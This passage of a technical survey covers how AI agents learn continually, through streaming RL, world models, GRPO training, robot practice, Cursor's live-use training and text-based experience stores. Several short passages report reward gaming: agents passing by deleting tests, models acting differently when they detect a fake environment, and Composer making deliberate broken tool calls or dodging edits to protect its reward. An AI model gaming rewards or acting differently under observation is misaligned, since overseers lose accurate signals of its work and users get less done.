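Most deep reinforcement learning agents avoid some of these problems by keeping past observations in a replay buffer and training on random batches from it. This mixes old experience with new and lets the agent use each observation many times. Lecture slides from the University of Alberta trace the method to Long-Ji Lin's 1992 work. They also report that deep reinforcement learning on robots with limited computing power had not worked, and that learning failed without a replay buffer.

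An agent with a large buffer needs memory and computing power that a small robot may not have. In a big world, the buffer also fills with experience of situations that no longer exist. Oak Lab wants its agents to learn without stored data, and *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) is the main evidence that deep networks can learn this way. Its algorithms use each observation as it arrives and then discard it.

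A single observation is noisy, and consecutive observations tend to be very similar, so one bad update can push the whole network in the wrong direction. The algorithms limit this effect by shrinking any update that would overshoot its target. They also put observations and rewards on a common scale, and start with most of the weights at zero so that each update disturbs less of the network. They learn more from each observation by using eligibility traces, which are fading records of how much each weight contributed to recent estimates. If the robot bumps into a chair, the trace lets it correct the values of the last several positions at once, without having stored those positions.

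On simulated robots and Atari games, the streaming algorithms learned about as much from a given amount of experience as standard methods that use stored batches. Earlier streaming methods often failed to learn at all on the same tasks. Most of these tasks have fixed rules, so the results are evidence that agents can learn stably without storage, but not that they can keep learning for a lifetime in a changing world.

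### Practising inside a world model

Discarding every observation is wasteful if experience is slow or dangerous to collect. Developers can instead use the observations to build a world model and then let the agent practise inside it. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system that does this for the video game Minecraft.

Dreamer 4 uses one network to compress video frames and a second, the dynamics model, to predict what comes next from the compressed frames and the player's actions. Small errors in one predicted frame can grow in later frames, so the researchers trained the dynamics model with a method that prevents this. The method also needs only a few calculations per frame.

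Training has three phases. The networks first learn to predict the game from videos and recorded actions. Then the system learns a model of the reward and a policy that imitates the players. Finally, it improves the policy by reinforcement learning on imagined games that the world model generates.

The test was to obtain a diamond, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game during training. It was the first agent to get diamonds under these conditions, but it succeeded in only 0.7 percent of attempts.

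Dreamer 4 shows that an agent can learn inside a model, which bears on Sutton's claim in the Sequoia Capital interview that no agent in the field has learned a model and then planned with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models that use abstractions the agent has discovered for itself. Dreamer 4 doesn't contradict the narrower claim, because it predicts the game frame by frame, while an OaK agent would predict the result of a whole option, such as walking to a cave.

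Dreamer 4 is also not a lifelong learner. All its data came from people, and it never played the real game in training, so it could not learn where its world model was wrong. Javed thinks agents should learn from simulators they build themselves, but must keep correcting those simulators from experience. A system like Dreamer 4 would have to update its networks continually to do this, which would risk forgetting and loss of plasticity in both the world model and the policy.

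### Nested Learning and Hope

*Nested Learning* (2025), a paper by Google researchers, addresses forgetting in language models by treating a model as a set of learning processes that run inside one another at different speeds. An ordinary language model has only the two extremes of speed, because its response to the current text changes with every word while its weights stay fixed.

The proposed alternative is a continuum memory system, a series of memory blocks that update at different rates. When a coding agent starts work on a new software project, a fast block could learn the name of a function within a few lines, a slower one could learn the project's conventions over several days, and the slowest would hold general knowledge of programming and hardly change. If the fast block overwrites something important, a slower block may still contain it.

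Hope, the researchers' model based on this idea, combines the memory blocks with a modified version of Google's Titans whose small memory network also learns how to change its own update rule. *Nested Learning* reports that Hope did better than comparable models at continual learning and at reasoning over long inputs, and remained competitive as a general language model.

The researchers are less hopeful than Sutton about ending forgetting. They describe it as a natural consequence of compression, because a network with limited capacity has to give something up to make room for new information. The big world hypothesis seems to support this view, since an agent much smaller than its world can't keep everything it learns. Sutton's remedy could still stop a single new example from destroying useful knowledge, but no choice of step sizes would give a finite network unlimited capacity. The practical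 aim is therefore to control what the agent forgets, and blocks with different speeds are one way to do that.

Hope's tests leave its value for agents uncertain. The models trained from scratch had up to about 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. They learned from text that people had selected, and did not have to act, explore or work out which of their actions had led to a reward. The tests also did not follow a model through months of use, when an agent would have to keep both its old skills and its ability to learn new ones.

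## Training language models by trial and error in many environments

Most large laboratories start with a language model trained on human text, let it attempt an enormous number of tasks that a program can check, and reinforce what worked. They then freeze the weights and release the model, rather than wait for a network that can learn for a lifetime. In his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes this as a bet that a model trained on millions of tasks in thousands of environments will pick up general skills, such as making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks despite errors and ambiguity.

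### The case for the bet

Trial and error works only if some trials succeed. An agent that typed random characters into a terminal would almost never fix a bug, so its reward would stay at 0 and it would learn nothing. A language model has already been trained on many bug reports and repairs, so it may fix one bug in ten when trial-and-error training begins. Training can then reinforce whatever led to those successes.

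The automatic check also avoids the ceiling that worried Silver and Sutton, because a test suite accepts any program that passes, including one that no human expert would have thought promising. Researchers dispute whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably, but either result is useful to someone who wants working code.

Patel also describes how supporters of the bet answer two common complaints. The first is that models in training learn far less from each example than a person does, about a millionth as much by his estimate. Supporters reply that the developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The second complaint is that a released model's weights no longer change. Supporters reply that this may not matter if the model can take in enough text at once. If a new employee needs six months to become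 useful, a future model might read six months of records before starting work. On this view, more training will overcome the lack of lifelong learning, as it overcame many supposedly fundamental problems in language processing.

### How a group of attempts trains the model

Once the model has attempted a task, the training process has to work out which attempts were better than expected. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a value function alongside the model to supply the expectation. This second network takes a lot of memory and computing power, as the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the group's average reward serves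 as the expectation. Each attempt then gets an advantage, a score for how far it beat or missed that average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts to fix a bug, and two of them pass the tests. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

- Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73.
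- Each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

Training raises the probability of every word the model wrote in successful attempts and lowers the probability of every word in failed ones. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If only one attempt in eight had passed, that attempt's advantage would have been +2.65.

GRPO limits each update so that a single lucky attempt can't change the model too much. In the settings given in *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, an update stops raising a word's probability once it has risen by 28 percent, and stops lowering it once it has fallen by 20 percent. A word in a successful attempt that started with a probability of 0.10 stops gaining at 0.128. The original method also penalises the model for drifting away from a reference version of itself, but Z.ai dropped this penalty to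 speed up learning.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses a variant that keeps a group only if it contains at least one right answer and one wrong one. Larger groups help with hard tasks. If the model solves a task once in a hundred tries, the chance that a group contains a success is about 8 percent with eight attempts and more than 25 percent with 32, the size Z.ai used.

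In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised a small model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. The method became famous a year later with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek first applied it directly to a pretrained model, without showing it worked examples of reasoning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the whole reward came from fixed rules, which matched the final answer or ran the code, and checked the format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages.

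DeepSeek fixed these faults in R1 by bringing back human examples. R1 is the best-known success of trial and error in language models, but its training alternated between imitating examples and learning from experience. DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then ran GRPO with rule-based rewards. It then had the model generate many answers, kept the best, and trained on about 800,000 samples that combined these answers with other material. A final round of reinforcement learning added preference rewards to make the model more helpful and harmless.

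### What an environment contains

R1's tasks mostly needed one long answer. An agent needs an environment to act in, which developers build from a task, a set of tools, a starting state and a checker.

*Li²SAO* (2026) describes a typical environment for coding agents. Each attempt runs in its own container, an isolated software environment that the agent can damage without affecting anything else. The container holds a project's files as they were before anyone solved the problem. OpenHands, a harness for coding agents, gives the model a command line and a file editor. When the agent finishes, the checker runs tests that should fail on the original files and pass after a correct repair. If the agent can edit those tests, it can pass by deleting them, so the checker needs its own copy.

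Public software projects are a good source of tasks because their histories contain both the reported problems and the accepted repairs. Z.ai collected about 10 million such pairs as text for an earlier stage of training. For reinforcement learning, it had just over 10,000 software environments, along with command-line tasks and searches that require several linked facts. There were presumably far fewer environments than pairs because it takes work to turn a written record into a project that runs and has a reliable test.

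The tasks also have to be difficult enough. For mathematics and science, Z.ai kept problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models from other companies could solve. The second condition matters because a problem that no model can solve may have a wrong answer key.

An environment should also resemble the setting where people will use the agent. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on the Composer 2 model at the coding company Cursor, says that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake. It then tries tricks to get a higher reward, so it may behave differently in training than it does for a customer.

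### From one answer to a long task

GRPO's formula stays the same when the model is trained as an agent. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the main change is that a sequence of observations and actions replaces the single answer. Because this sequence can be very long, developers have had to change how they run the training.

One attempt to fix a bug may take two minutes and another an hour. If training waits for every attempt in the group to finish, expensive chips sit idle. Z.ai therefore runs the attempts on one set of chips and updates the weights on another, so that neither process waits for the other. *MOLT* (2026) reports that a training framework of this kind ran 2.40 times as fast as the synchronous version. The system in *Li²SAO* replaces the weights between steps of an unfinished attempt, so one version of the model may open a file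 and a later version may edit it.

The drawback is that the model learns partly from actions that its current version might not have taken. The software that runs the model can also give slightly different probabilities from the software that trains it, even with the same weights. When the two probabilities for a word differ by more than a factor of 2, Z.ai excludes that word from its reasoning training. Even small inconsistencies can severely disrupt training. GLM-5 saves computation by using only the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions in its input. When the procedure for selecting them could give different results on identical input, the model's performance collapsed after a few training steps.

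Long tasks also make credit assignment harder. In plain GRPO, every action in an attempt shares one advantage. If the agent made forty edits and only the last one helped to fix the bug, all forty get +1.73. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, a useless action that appears equally often in successes and failures is neither encouraged nor discouraged on average over many attempts. But the longer the task, the more attempts it takes to separate useful actions from useless ones that occurred alongside them.

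*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as fast becoming the standard for agents, but recommends combining it with finer credit assignment. One way is to compare attempts that reached the same situation. Suppose four attempts arrive at the same failing test. Two print intermediate results and succeed, while two rewrite the whole file and fail. Comparing only these four, printing gets +1 and rewriting gets −1, whatever the agents did earlier. A method called GiGPO adds this comparison to GRPO's comparison of whole attempts. *MetaResearcher* (2026) credits GiGPO with a gain of more than 12 percent over plain GRPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

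Another method, BEACON, splits a long attempt into segments at milestones and shapes the reward around them. Milestones give earlier feedback, but someone has to choose them. An agent can also learn to collect the intermediate rewards without finishing the task, as the CoastRunners boat did.

### Tasks that nobody can repeat a thousand times

Patel's main objection to the bet is that a task must be "grindable" as well as automatically checkable. By this he means that many copies of the agent can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. He points to agents that operate a computer through its screen, which have improved much more slowly than coding agents even though it is easy to check, for example, whether an order went through on a shopping site. A developer can give each of a thousand coding agents its own copy of a software project, but Amazon would soon block that many agents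 if they practised on its checkout page. He grants that other causes contribute, including a shortage of good visual training data.

Developers can build copies of popular websites and office programs for training, and better coding agents will make this cheaper. Patel thinks computer use may soon be solved this way. He is more doubtful that the method will work for founding a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. Each attempt takes months or years in the real world, and nobody can rerun an election with a different speech to see which sentence mattered.

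The laboratories are betting that training on repeatable tasks will carry over to these others. Patel sees a hint that it won't in a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones. If skills don't carry over even from short inputs to long ones, Patel asks, how would they carry over from office tasks to building a company? He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

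Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that developers would not need millions of recorded attempts at every job if they automated AI research first, because the automated researchers could invent a learning method that needs far fewer examples. Today's inefficient methods would still have to produce an excellent AI researcher. That is easier than mastering every profession, since many AI experiments run entirely on computers, but nobody has yet shown that it will work.

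### Learning from consequences without a reward

Many websites do not show whether an agent has succeeded. For example, a form may appear to go through even though one field is wrong. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) let agents learn from what happens after they act instead of from a reward.

Zhang and colleagues begin with recordings of an expert doing a task. At each step, the agent proposes several actions that the expert did not take, tries them and records the results. The results are used in two ways. In implicit world modeling, the model learns to predict the result of each action, such as the error message that follows an invalid date, and then learns to imitate the expert. In self-reflection, the model compares the results, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and then trains on the explanation together with the expert's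 action. For example, if the task is to buy a shirt for under $20, and the expert clicked on a blue one for $15 while the agent tried a red one for $30, the explanation would be that the red shirt is over budget.

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on three small language models in eight environments, and both beat plain imitation every time. The results for the largest of the three, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, show how much the gains vary:

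| Environment | Imitation | World modeling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (calling software tools) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (answering by search) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
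| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The figures are success rates in percent, except for SearchQA, where they measure the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. Self-reflection helped most when a plan had to satisfy several conditions. The agent still failed more than 90% of the time on the realistic websites, where a method without rewards is most needed.

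The benefit seems to depend on trying the actions. When the model wrote explanations for the expert's choices without seeing alternatives, its WebShop score fell from 47.3 to 25.0. The method also saves human effort. On WebShop, an agent trained on an eighth of the expert recordings plus its own experience beat one trained to imitate all the recordings.

Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on three of the environments that provide rewards. Models that had gone through early experience performed better after GRPO than those trained beforehand only by imitation. Models that skipped both stages performed worst and trained unstably, which supports the laboratories' practice of starting from human examples.

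Two of Patel's difficulties remain. The environment must still allow resets, because the agent has to return to the same step to try each alternative action. And because both methods end by training the model on the expert's actions, an agent that finds a better action has no reward to show that it is better. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they let the agent try many alternatives. Some of these also led to success, and self-reflection stopped improving.

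### A robot that practises

A robot in a real kitchen can't make eight attempts in parallel from an identical start. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that learns from a few hundred attempts at a time. It is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Before it practised, it trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by people operating many kinds of robot.

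The robot loses 1 point for every step it takes and many more if the attempt fails. A person judges whether each attempt succeeded. The researchers use these results to train a value function that in effect estimates how many steps remain before success. Suppose the estimate is 300 steps when the robot picks up the coffee filter. After 50 more steps, it should be 250. If it is 220, the robot is 30 steps ahead of expectation. If the robot has dropped the filter and the estimate is 400, the robot is 150 steps behind. The value function can therefore show when the mistake happened, even when a person has judged only the whole attempt.

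The researchers then label every recorded action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" and train the model to reproduce all of them. During use, they give it the positive label, and it produces the kind of movement that had that label in training. This lets the model learn from failed attempts, which a method that imitates only successes would discard. People can also take over the controls during an attempt, and their corrections always count as positive.

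The robot trained in rounds, collecting a batch of attempts before each update. For boxes, it made 600 attempts on its own and 360 with human corrections in each round. Output fell after the first round and reached twice the original level after the second. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised the number folded per hour by half. On making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight.

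Practice could also remove a particular fault. The robot had often folded a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 percent of the time when success required the collar to face up.

This partly answers Patel, because the robot learned from far fewer attempts than a typical game-playing program needs. It still relied on people to judge the attempts, put the objects back and correct large mistakes. Amin and colleagues describe its exploration as "largely greedy", meaning that it mostly repeats what it already does with small random variations. The robot refined skills that people had demonstrated and had little chance of discovering a completely different way to fold a shirt.

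Each update started again from the original pretrained model and used all the data collected so far, because this kept errors from building up over the rounds. Working in rounds also lets developers test a new policy on the robot before using it to collect more data, an advantage that the survey *Physical AI* (2026) stresses. The survey recommends reporting human interventions and safety incidents as well as success, but Amin and colleagues' main comparisons cover only success and speed.

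### Turning use into training

Patel also objects that running released models for users does almost nothing to improve them, although he estimates that it takes up 30 to 50 percent of laboratories' computing power. Yet a model encounters the real habits of an organisation, and makes the mistakes that matter there, only when it is in use. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who does endless case studies but is never allowed to take an internship. He doesn't think longer and longer inputs will solve this, because the stored text keeps growing, while a person compresses experience into something more general.

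Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, propose a way to do this compression without a reward. The model first reads the records of its own attempts and writes down general lessons. The researchers then make two copies of the model and include the lessons in the input of only one. That copy stays fixed, while training adjusts the other copy's weights until its probabilities match those of the fixed copy.

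Suppose the lesson is that H marks a hole on a map. The model might give a 5 percent probability to stepping onto an H when the lesson is in its input, and 60 percent when it isn't. Training lowers the 60 percent towards 5 percent. The model then avoids holes without the lesson, which frees its input for new lessons, and the cycle can begin again with better attempts. The company needs only the users' records, not access to the places where they use the model.

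Dong and colleagues tested this on two simple games without telling the models the rules. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, one model won 7.5 percent of games at first, 18.2 percent with lessons in its input, and 21.4 percent after training moved the lessons into its weights. Moving raw records into the weights instead gave only 7.8 percent, so the improvement depended on writing the lessons. In Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid with holes, a small model's win rate rose from 7.3 to 31.1 percent with its own lessons, but only to 22.7 percent with a larger model's. The larger model's lessons may have called for strategies that the smaller one could not carry out.

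Training the small model on its own answers also caused little forgetting. Its ability to follow unrelated instructions stayed close to the original level, but clearly declined when the model was trained on answers written by the copy with the lessons.

These games are much simpler than workplace tasks. The Frozen Lake grid had nine squares, and after every move the game reported whether the player had hit a wall, fallen into a hole or reached the goal, which is clearer feedback than most users give. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Answers in Frozen Lake shrank to about 70 percent of their original length, which Dong and colleagues count as a benefit. But Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that models trained to match a better-informed teacher wrote fewer phrases that signal checking, backtracking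 or doubt, even after allowing for shorter answers. Skipping checks saves time on an easy grid, but a model that does so may miss errors on a hard problem.

### Cursor's training on live use

At least one company, Cursor, already repeatedly trains models on what its users do. The first was Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. Cursor reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and that it learns from whether users accept or reject its suggestions. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version before it can collect data to train the next. According to Cursor's post, one cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

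*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company extended this to Composer, its coding agent. Composer is trained mainly in simulated coding environments, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that its two latest versions started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Training on live use adds real users, whom the simulations represent less well than any other part of the work.

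Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words and parts of words) from users' sessions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. It then runs the new version through several sets of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Jackson and colleagues do not give the full reward formula, but say that part of it depends on the model's edits.

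In an experiment that compared versions of Composer on live users, the share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. These gains are small, but the company can repeat the cycle several times a day. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether or when the improvements level off.

Composer also found two ways to game its reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad results. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply if Cursor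 had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users complain when the agent does not do its job. The clarifying questions are a poor example of this, because a sensible-looking question gives a user little reason to complain, and the company discovered the problem through its monitoring.

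Most Composer sessions are still short, so feedback usually arrives within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for hours before a user looks at the result. Users will then judge finished work, which should make their feedback more reliable, but they will give it less often and each judgment will cover many more actions.

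## Keeping the model fixed and storing experience as text

Cursor can train Composer on its users' experience because it controls the model's weights. A company that rents a model from another developer usually can't do this, but it can still have the agent keep notes in an experience store.

### What notes can and can't carry

Notes stored as text can outlast the model that wrote them. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExpHarness* that a company which retrains a model on its own experience may have to repeat the work whenever a stronger model comes out, whereas it can give the same notes to the new one. Writing notes is also cheap. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted a model to a financial labelling task in *Agentic Context Engineering* for about $2.90 in usage fees. The notes make every later input longer, but providers can cache text that recurs from task to task, and in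 a test with GPT-5.1 this cut the cost of the input by 83 percent. Because the notes are plain text, people can read them and delete a wrong or private one without touching the rest, which is much harder to do with a single lesson stored in a model's billions of weights.

Text is a poor way to store some skills. A note can specify which file a coding agent should edit, but it probably won't make a weak agent good at programming. In the Sokoban experiment by Dong and colleagues, the model did somewhat better after training moved its lessons from the input into the weights.

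The agent also has to find the right note. Most stores retrieve notes from tasks that resemble the new one, but those notes may not apply, and the most useful advice may come from a task that looked quite different. An agent that misunderstands why it failed will also write down the wrong reason and then act on it.

### From a failed repair to a stored lesson

Most experience stores work in roughly the same way. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to correct the date format in an app.

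1. The agent attempts the task. It corrects a file in the project's "client" folder, but the build script then regenerates that file from a template and wipes out the correction.
2. It judges the outcome, using a test, a user's reaction or another model's opinion. Here the test still fails.
3. It extracts a lesson from the trajectory: "Files in the client folder are generated. Edit the templates instead."
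4. It adds the lesson to the store or revises an existing entry.
5. When a later task looks similar, the harness retrieves the lesson and puts it into the model's input.

A week later, the agent has to rename a field in another generated file. It reads the lesson, edits the template and succeeds at once. Then someone reports a bug in a handwritten file in the same folder. The harness retrieves the same lesson, and the agent wastes time looking for a template that doesn't exist.

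The lesson was wrong from the start because the agent wrote a rule about the whole folder when the failure had shown only that one file was generated. A note saying "If a change disappears after a build, check whether the file is generated" would have helped with the first task and done no harm in the second. To correct the note now, the agent has to notice that the note caused the trouble.

### Reflexion, Voyager and ExpeL

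Three systems from 2023 introduced most of these ideas. A Reflexion agent that fails a task writes down what went wrong and tries the same task again. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) objects that such an agent has to start from scratch on the next task, and that many real tasks can't be repeated. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stores its lessons as working programs, which it can run again or combine into larger ones.

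ExpeL carried written lessons over to new tasks. It used Reflexion to retry each practice task, then compared failed attempts with successful ones to extract general insights. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026) criticise ExpeL for needing those retries and for adding every insight to every later task, even when irrelevant, which works less well as the list grows.

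### ReasoningBank

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores general strategies without the details of how the agent carried them out. Each entry has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. After every task, a language model reads the trajectory and judges, without seeing the correct answer, whether the attempt succeeded. The agent then writes several entries about what worked or what to avoid. For the next task, the harness turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetches the entries from past tasks with the closest embeddings.

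Ouyang and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with an agent without memory, with Synapse, which stores whole trajectories, and with Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines taken from successful attempts. On WebArena's realistic websites, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 40.5 percent of the time without memory, 42.1 percent with Synapse, 44.1 percent with Agent Workflow Memory and 48.8 percent with ReasoningBank. Two other models gained 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points with ReasoningBank compared with no memory. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 34.2 to 38.8 percent and saved about three steps per task.

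Learning from failures as well as successes raised ReasoningBank's success rate on the shopping tasks from 46.5 to 49.7 percent. Agent Workflow Memory did worse when it also learned from failures, presumably because an agent that follows a routine copied from a failed attempt is likely to fail again.

The judge was right only 72.7 percent of the time on these tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges that were 70 to 90 percent accurate, the agent's success rate hardly changed. This may be because the agent can still draw sensible advice from a misjudged attempt.

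The evidence that lessons carry over between websites is weaker than the ReasoningBank paper suggests. ReasoningBank beat the other methods on tasks that involve several sites, but there were only 29 of these tasks, and each model completed one or two more of them with ReasoningBank than with no memory.

ReasoningBank only adds entries, so old advice keeps its detail. However, nothing removes entries that are wrong or outdated.

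### Agentic Context Engineering

An agent that revises its notes can improve or ruin them. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method, has the model repeatedly rewrite all its notes. Zhang and colleagues observed what they call context collapse in such an agent working in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email. By step 60, its notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step, the model shortened the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent it scored without notes.

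Their own method, Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), keeps the notes as a list of separate entries and never has a model rewrite the whole text. Each entry has an identifier and two counters for how often the agent has found it helpful or harmful. One copy of the model does the task, another extracts lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into small additions and changes. Ordinary software merges these into the list, and a comparison of embeddings finds duplicates to remove. The lesson about the client folder would by now have one helpful and one harmful mark, which might lead the model to narrow it.

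ACE also differs from ReasoningBank in that it keeps a long playbook, with specifics such as how to call a certain tool and code that the agent can reuse. The agent reads the playbook and picks out what is relevant. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because they think language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed instructions than with short, general ones. They concede that some tasks need only a single rule.

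DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4 percent on AppWorld without notes. GEPA, a method that searches for better instructions, raised the average to 46.4 percent. ACE raised it to 59.4 percent with access to the correct answers to its practice tasks, and to 57.2 percent with only the feedback from running its code. Zhang and colleagues also let agents keep learning during the test, where Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 51.9 percent. ACE scored 59.5 percent when it started with a playbook built from practice tasks and 56.1 percent when it started with an empty one, which cut its lead from 7.6 points to 4.2.

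ACE depends heavily on feedback. On the financial labelling task, the model scored 70.7 percent without notes. Learning during the test raised this to 76.7 percent when ACE received the correct answer after each question, but lowered it to 67.3 percent when it didn't. When a program crashes, the agent has evidence of a mistake, but a wrong label on a financial document looks much like a right one.

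*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that revises both its notes and its procedure for writing them. It reached higher accuracy than ACE on the practice tasks with 4.8 times fewer attempts.

### Choosing which lessons to read

Experiential Reflective Learning, a method from Allard and colleagues, involves no training. The agent attempts each practice task once, then writes down a lesson and when it applies. For example, one lesson is to look up meeting invitees' addresses in the contacts app before emailing them. For a new task, a language model breaks the request into likely steps, scores all the stored lessons and picks 20.

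Allard and colleagues tested this on Gaia2, a simulated phone with 12 apps. The agent practised with one set of contacts, files and calendars and was tested on others, so it couldn't reuse remembered answers. With lessons, its success rate rose from 48.3 to 56.1 percent, while ExpeL reached 50.9 percent. Showing the agent whole past trajectories instead of lessons gave 46.4 percent, slightly worse than showing it nothing. The test had 76 tasks, so the gain from lessons was about six tasks per run.

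The notes mainly helped the agent consistently solve tasks that it could sometimes solve already. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose by 8.3 percentage points on one type of task and 10.6 on the other, while the share it solved at least once rose by less. We would expect this if text conveys facts and reminders better than it conveys new skills.

With lessons picked at random, performance peaked at 40 to 60 lessons and then declined, and even the best random selection scored 53.8 percent. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini, but the stronger GPT-5.2 chose its lessons, so a company that used the small model for both jobs might gain less. On a customer service benchmark, the method raised success only from 36.7 to 38.0 percent. In the telecoms part, where faults combine in many ways and the customer also has to act, the share of tasks solved in all three runs fell from 10 percent to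 zero.

ExpHarness trains a small model to control the choice. The main model stays fixed. The store links similar lessons to each other, and for each task the small model sets two numbers. One determines how far the search follows links away from the closest matches, and the other how much a lesson's past usefulness counts compared with its similarity to the task. In training, the main model does every task with and without the lessons, and the small model receives

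reward = (score with lessons − score without) + h·(score with lessons)

where h is a fixed weight. With h = 0.5, lessons that turn a failure into a success earn 1.5, and lessons that turn a success into a failure earn −1. If the model succeeds either way, the lessons still earn 0.5. The same reward updates the usefulness estimate of every lesson the model read, so a useless note can build up a good record by appearing on easy tasks or next to better notes.

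On a mixture of household tasks and AppWorld, the open model Qwen3-32B scored 25.1 percent without memory, 44.0 percent with the best rival method and 53.4 percent with ExpHarness. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 38.3 to 62.3 percent. Feng and colleagues tested ExpHarness without the links or the usefulness estimates, but did not isolate the effect of training the small model, so it is unclear how much that training contributes. They also froze the store before the test, so the results don't show whether it would keep improving in use.

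In this comparison, the benefit of a memory store depended heavily on the model that read it. ReasoningBank raised Gemini's score by 14.2 points but Qwen's by only 1.7. With Mem0, another memory system, both models scored lower than with no memory.

### Training a model to write the lessons

Shalev and colleagues keep the actor model fixed and train a second model, the reflector, to write the actor's instructions. The reflector reads three or five attempts and the instructions the actor was following, then writes new instructions. In training, the actor repeats the same tasks with the new instructions, and its success rate is the reflector's reward. In testing, the actor gets new tasks each time, and these are of types the reflector never saw in training.

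Both models began as the same 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. On household tasks that involve cooling an object, the actor succeeded 13.3 percent of the time with its initial instructions, 42.4 percent after an untrained reflector had revised them and 49.2 percent after a trained one had. The untrained reflector therefore produced most of the improvement. The absolute figures are probably too high, because Shalev and colleagues picked the best of ten sets of instructions using the same tasks on which they report the score. They did this for both reflectors.

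Shalev and colleagues also tested reflectors trained on MiniHack, a set of small grid games, on the household tasks. The reflector that read five attempts at a time beat its untrained counterpart on four of the six task types and nearly doubled success on tasks that involve heating an object. The reflector that read three at a time did worse than the untrained model on all six. They attribute this to the smaller batches, which more often contained no successful attempt to learn from.

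*Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division of labour with more thorough controls. An actor with fixed weights attempts a problem, a coach reads the attempt and writes short advice, and the actor tries again. For each attempt, the coach writes eight different pieces of advice, and GRPO reinforces those that led the actor to a correct answer. The actor and the coach start as copies of the same model.

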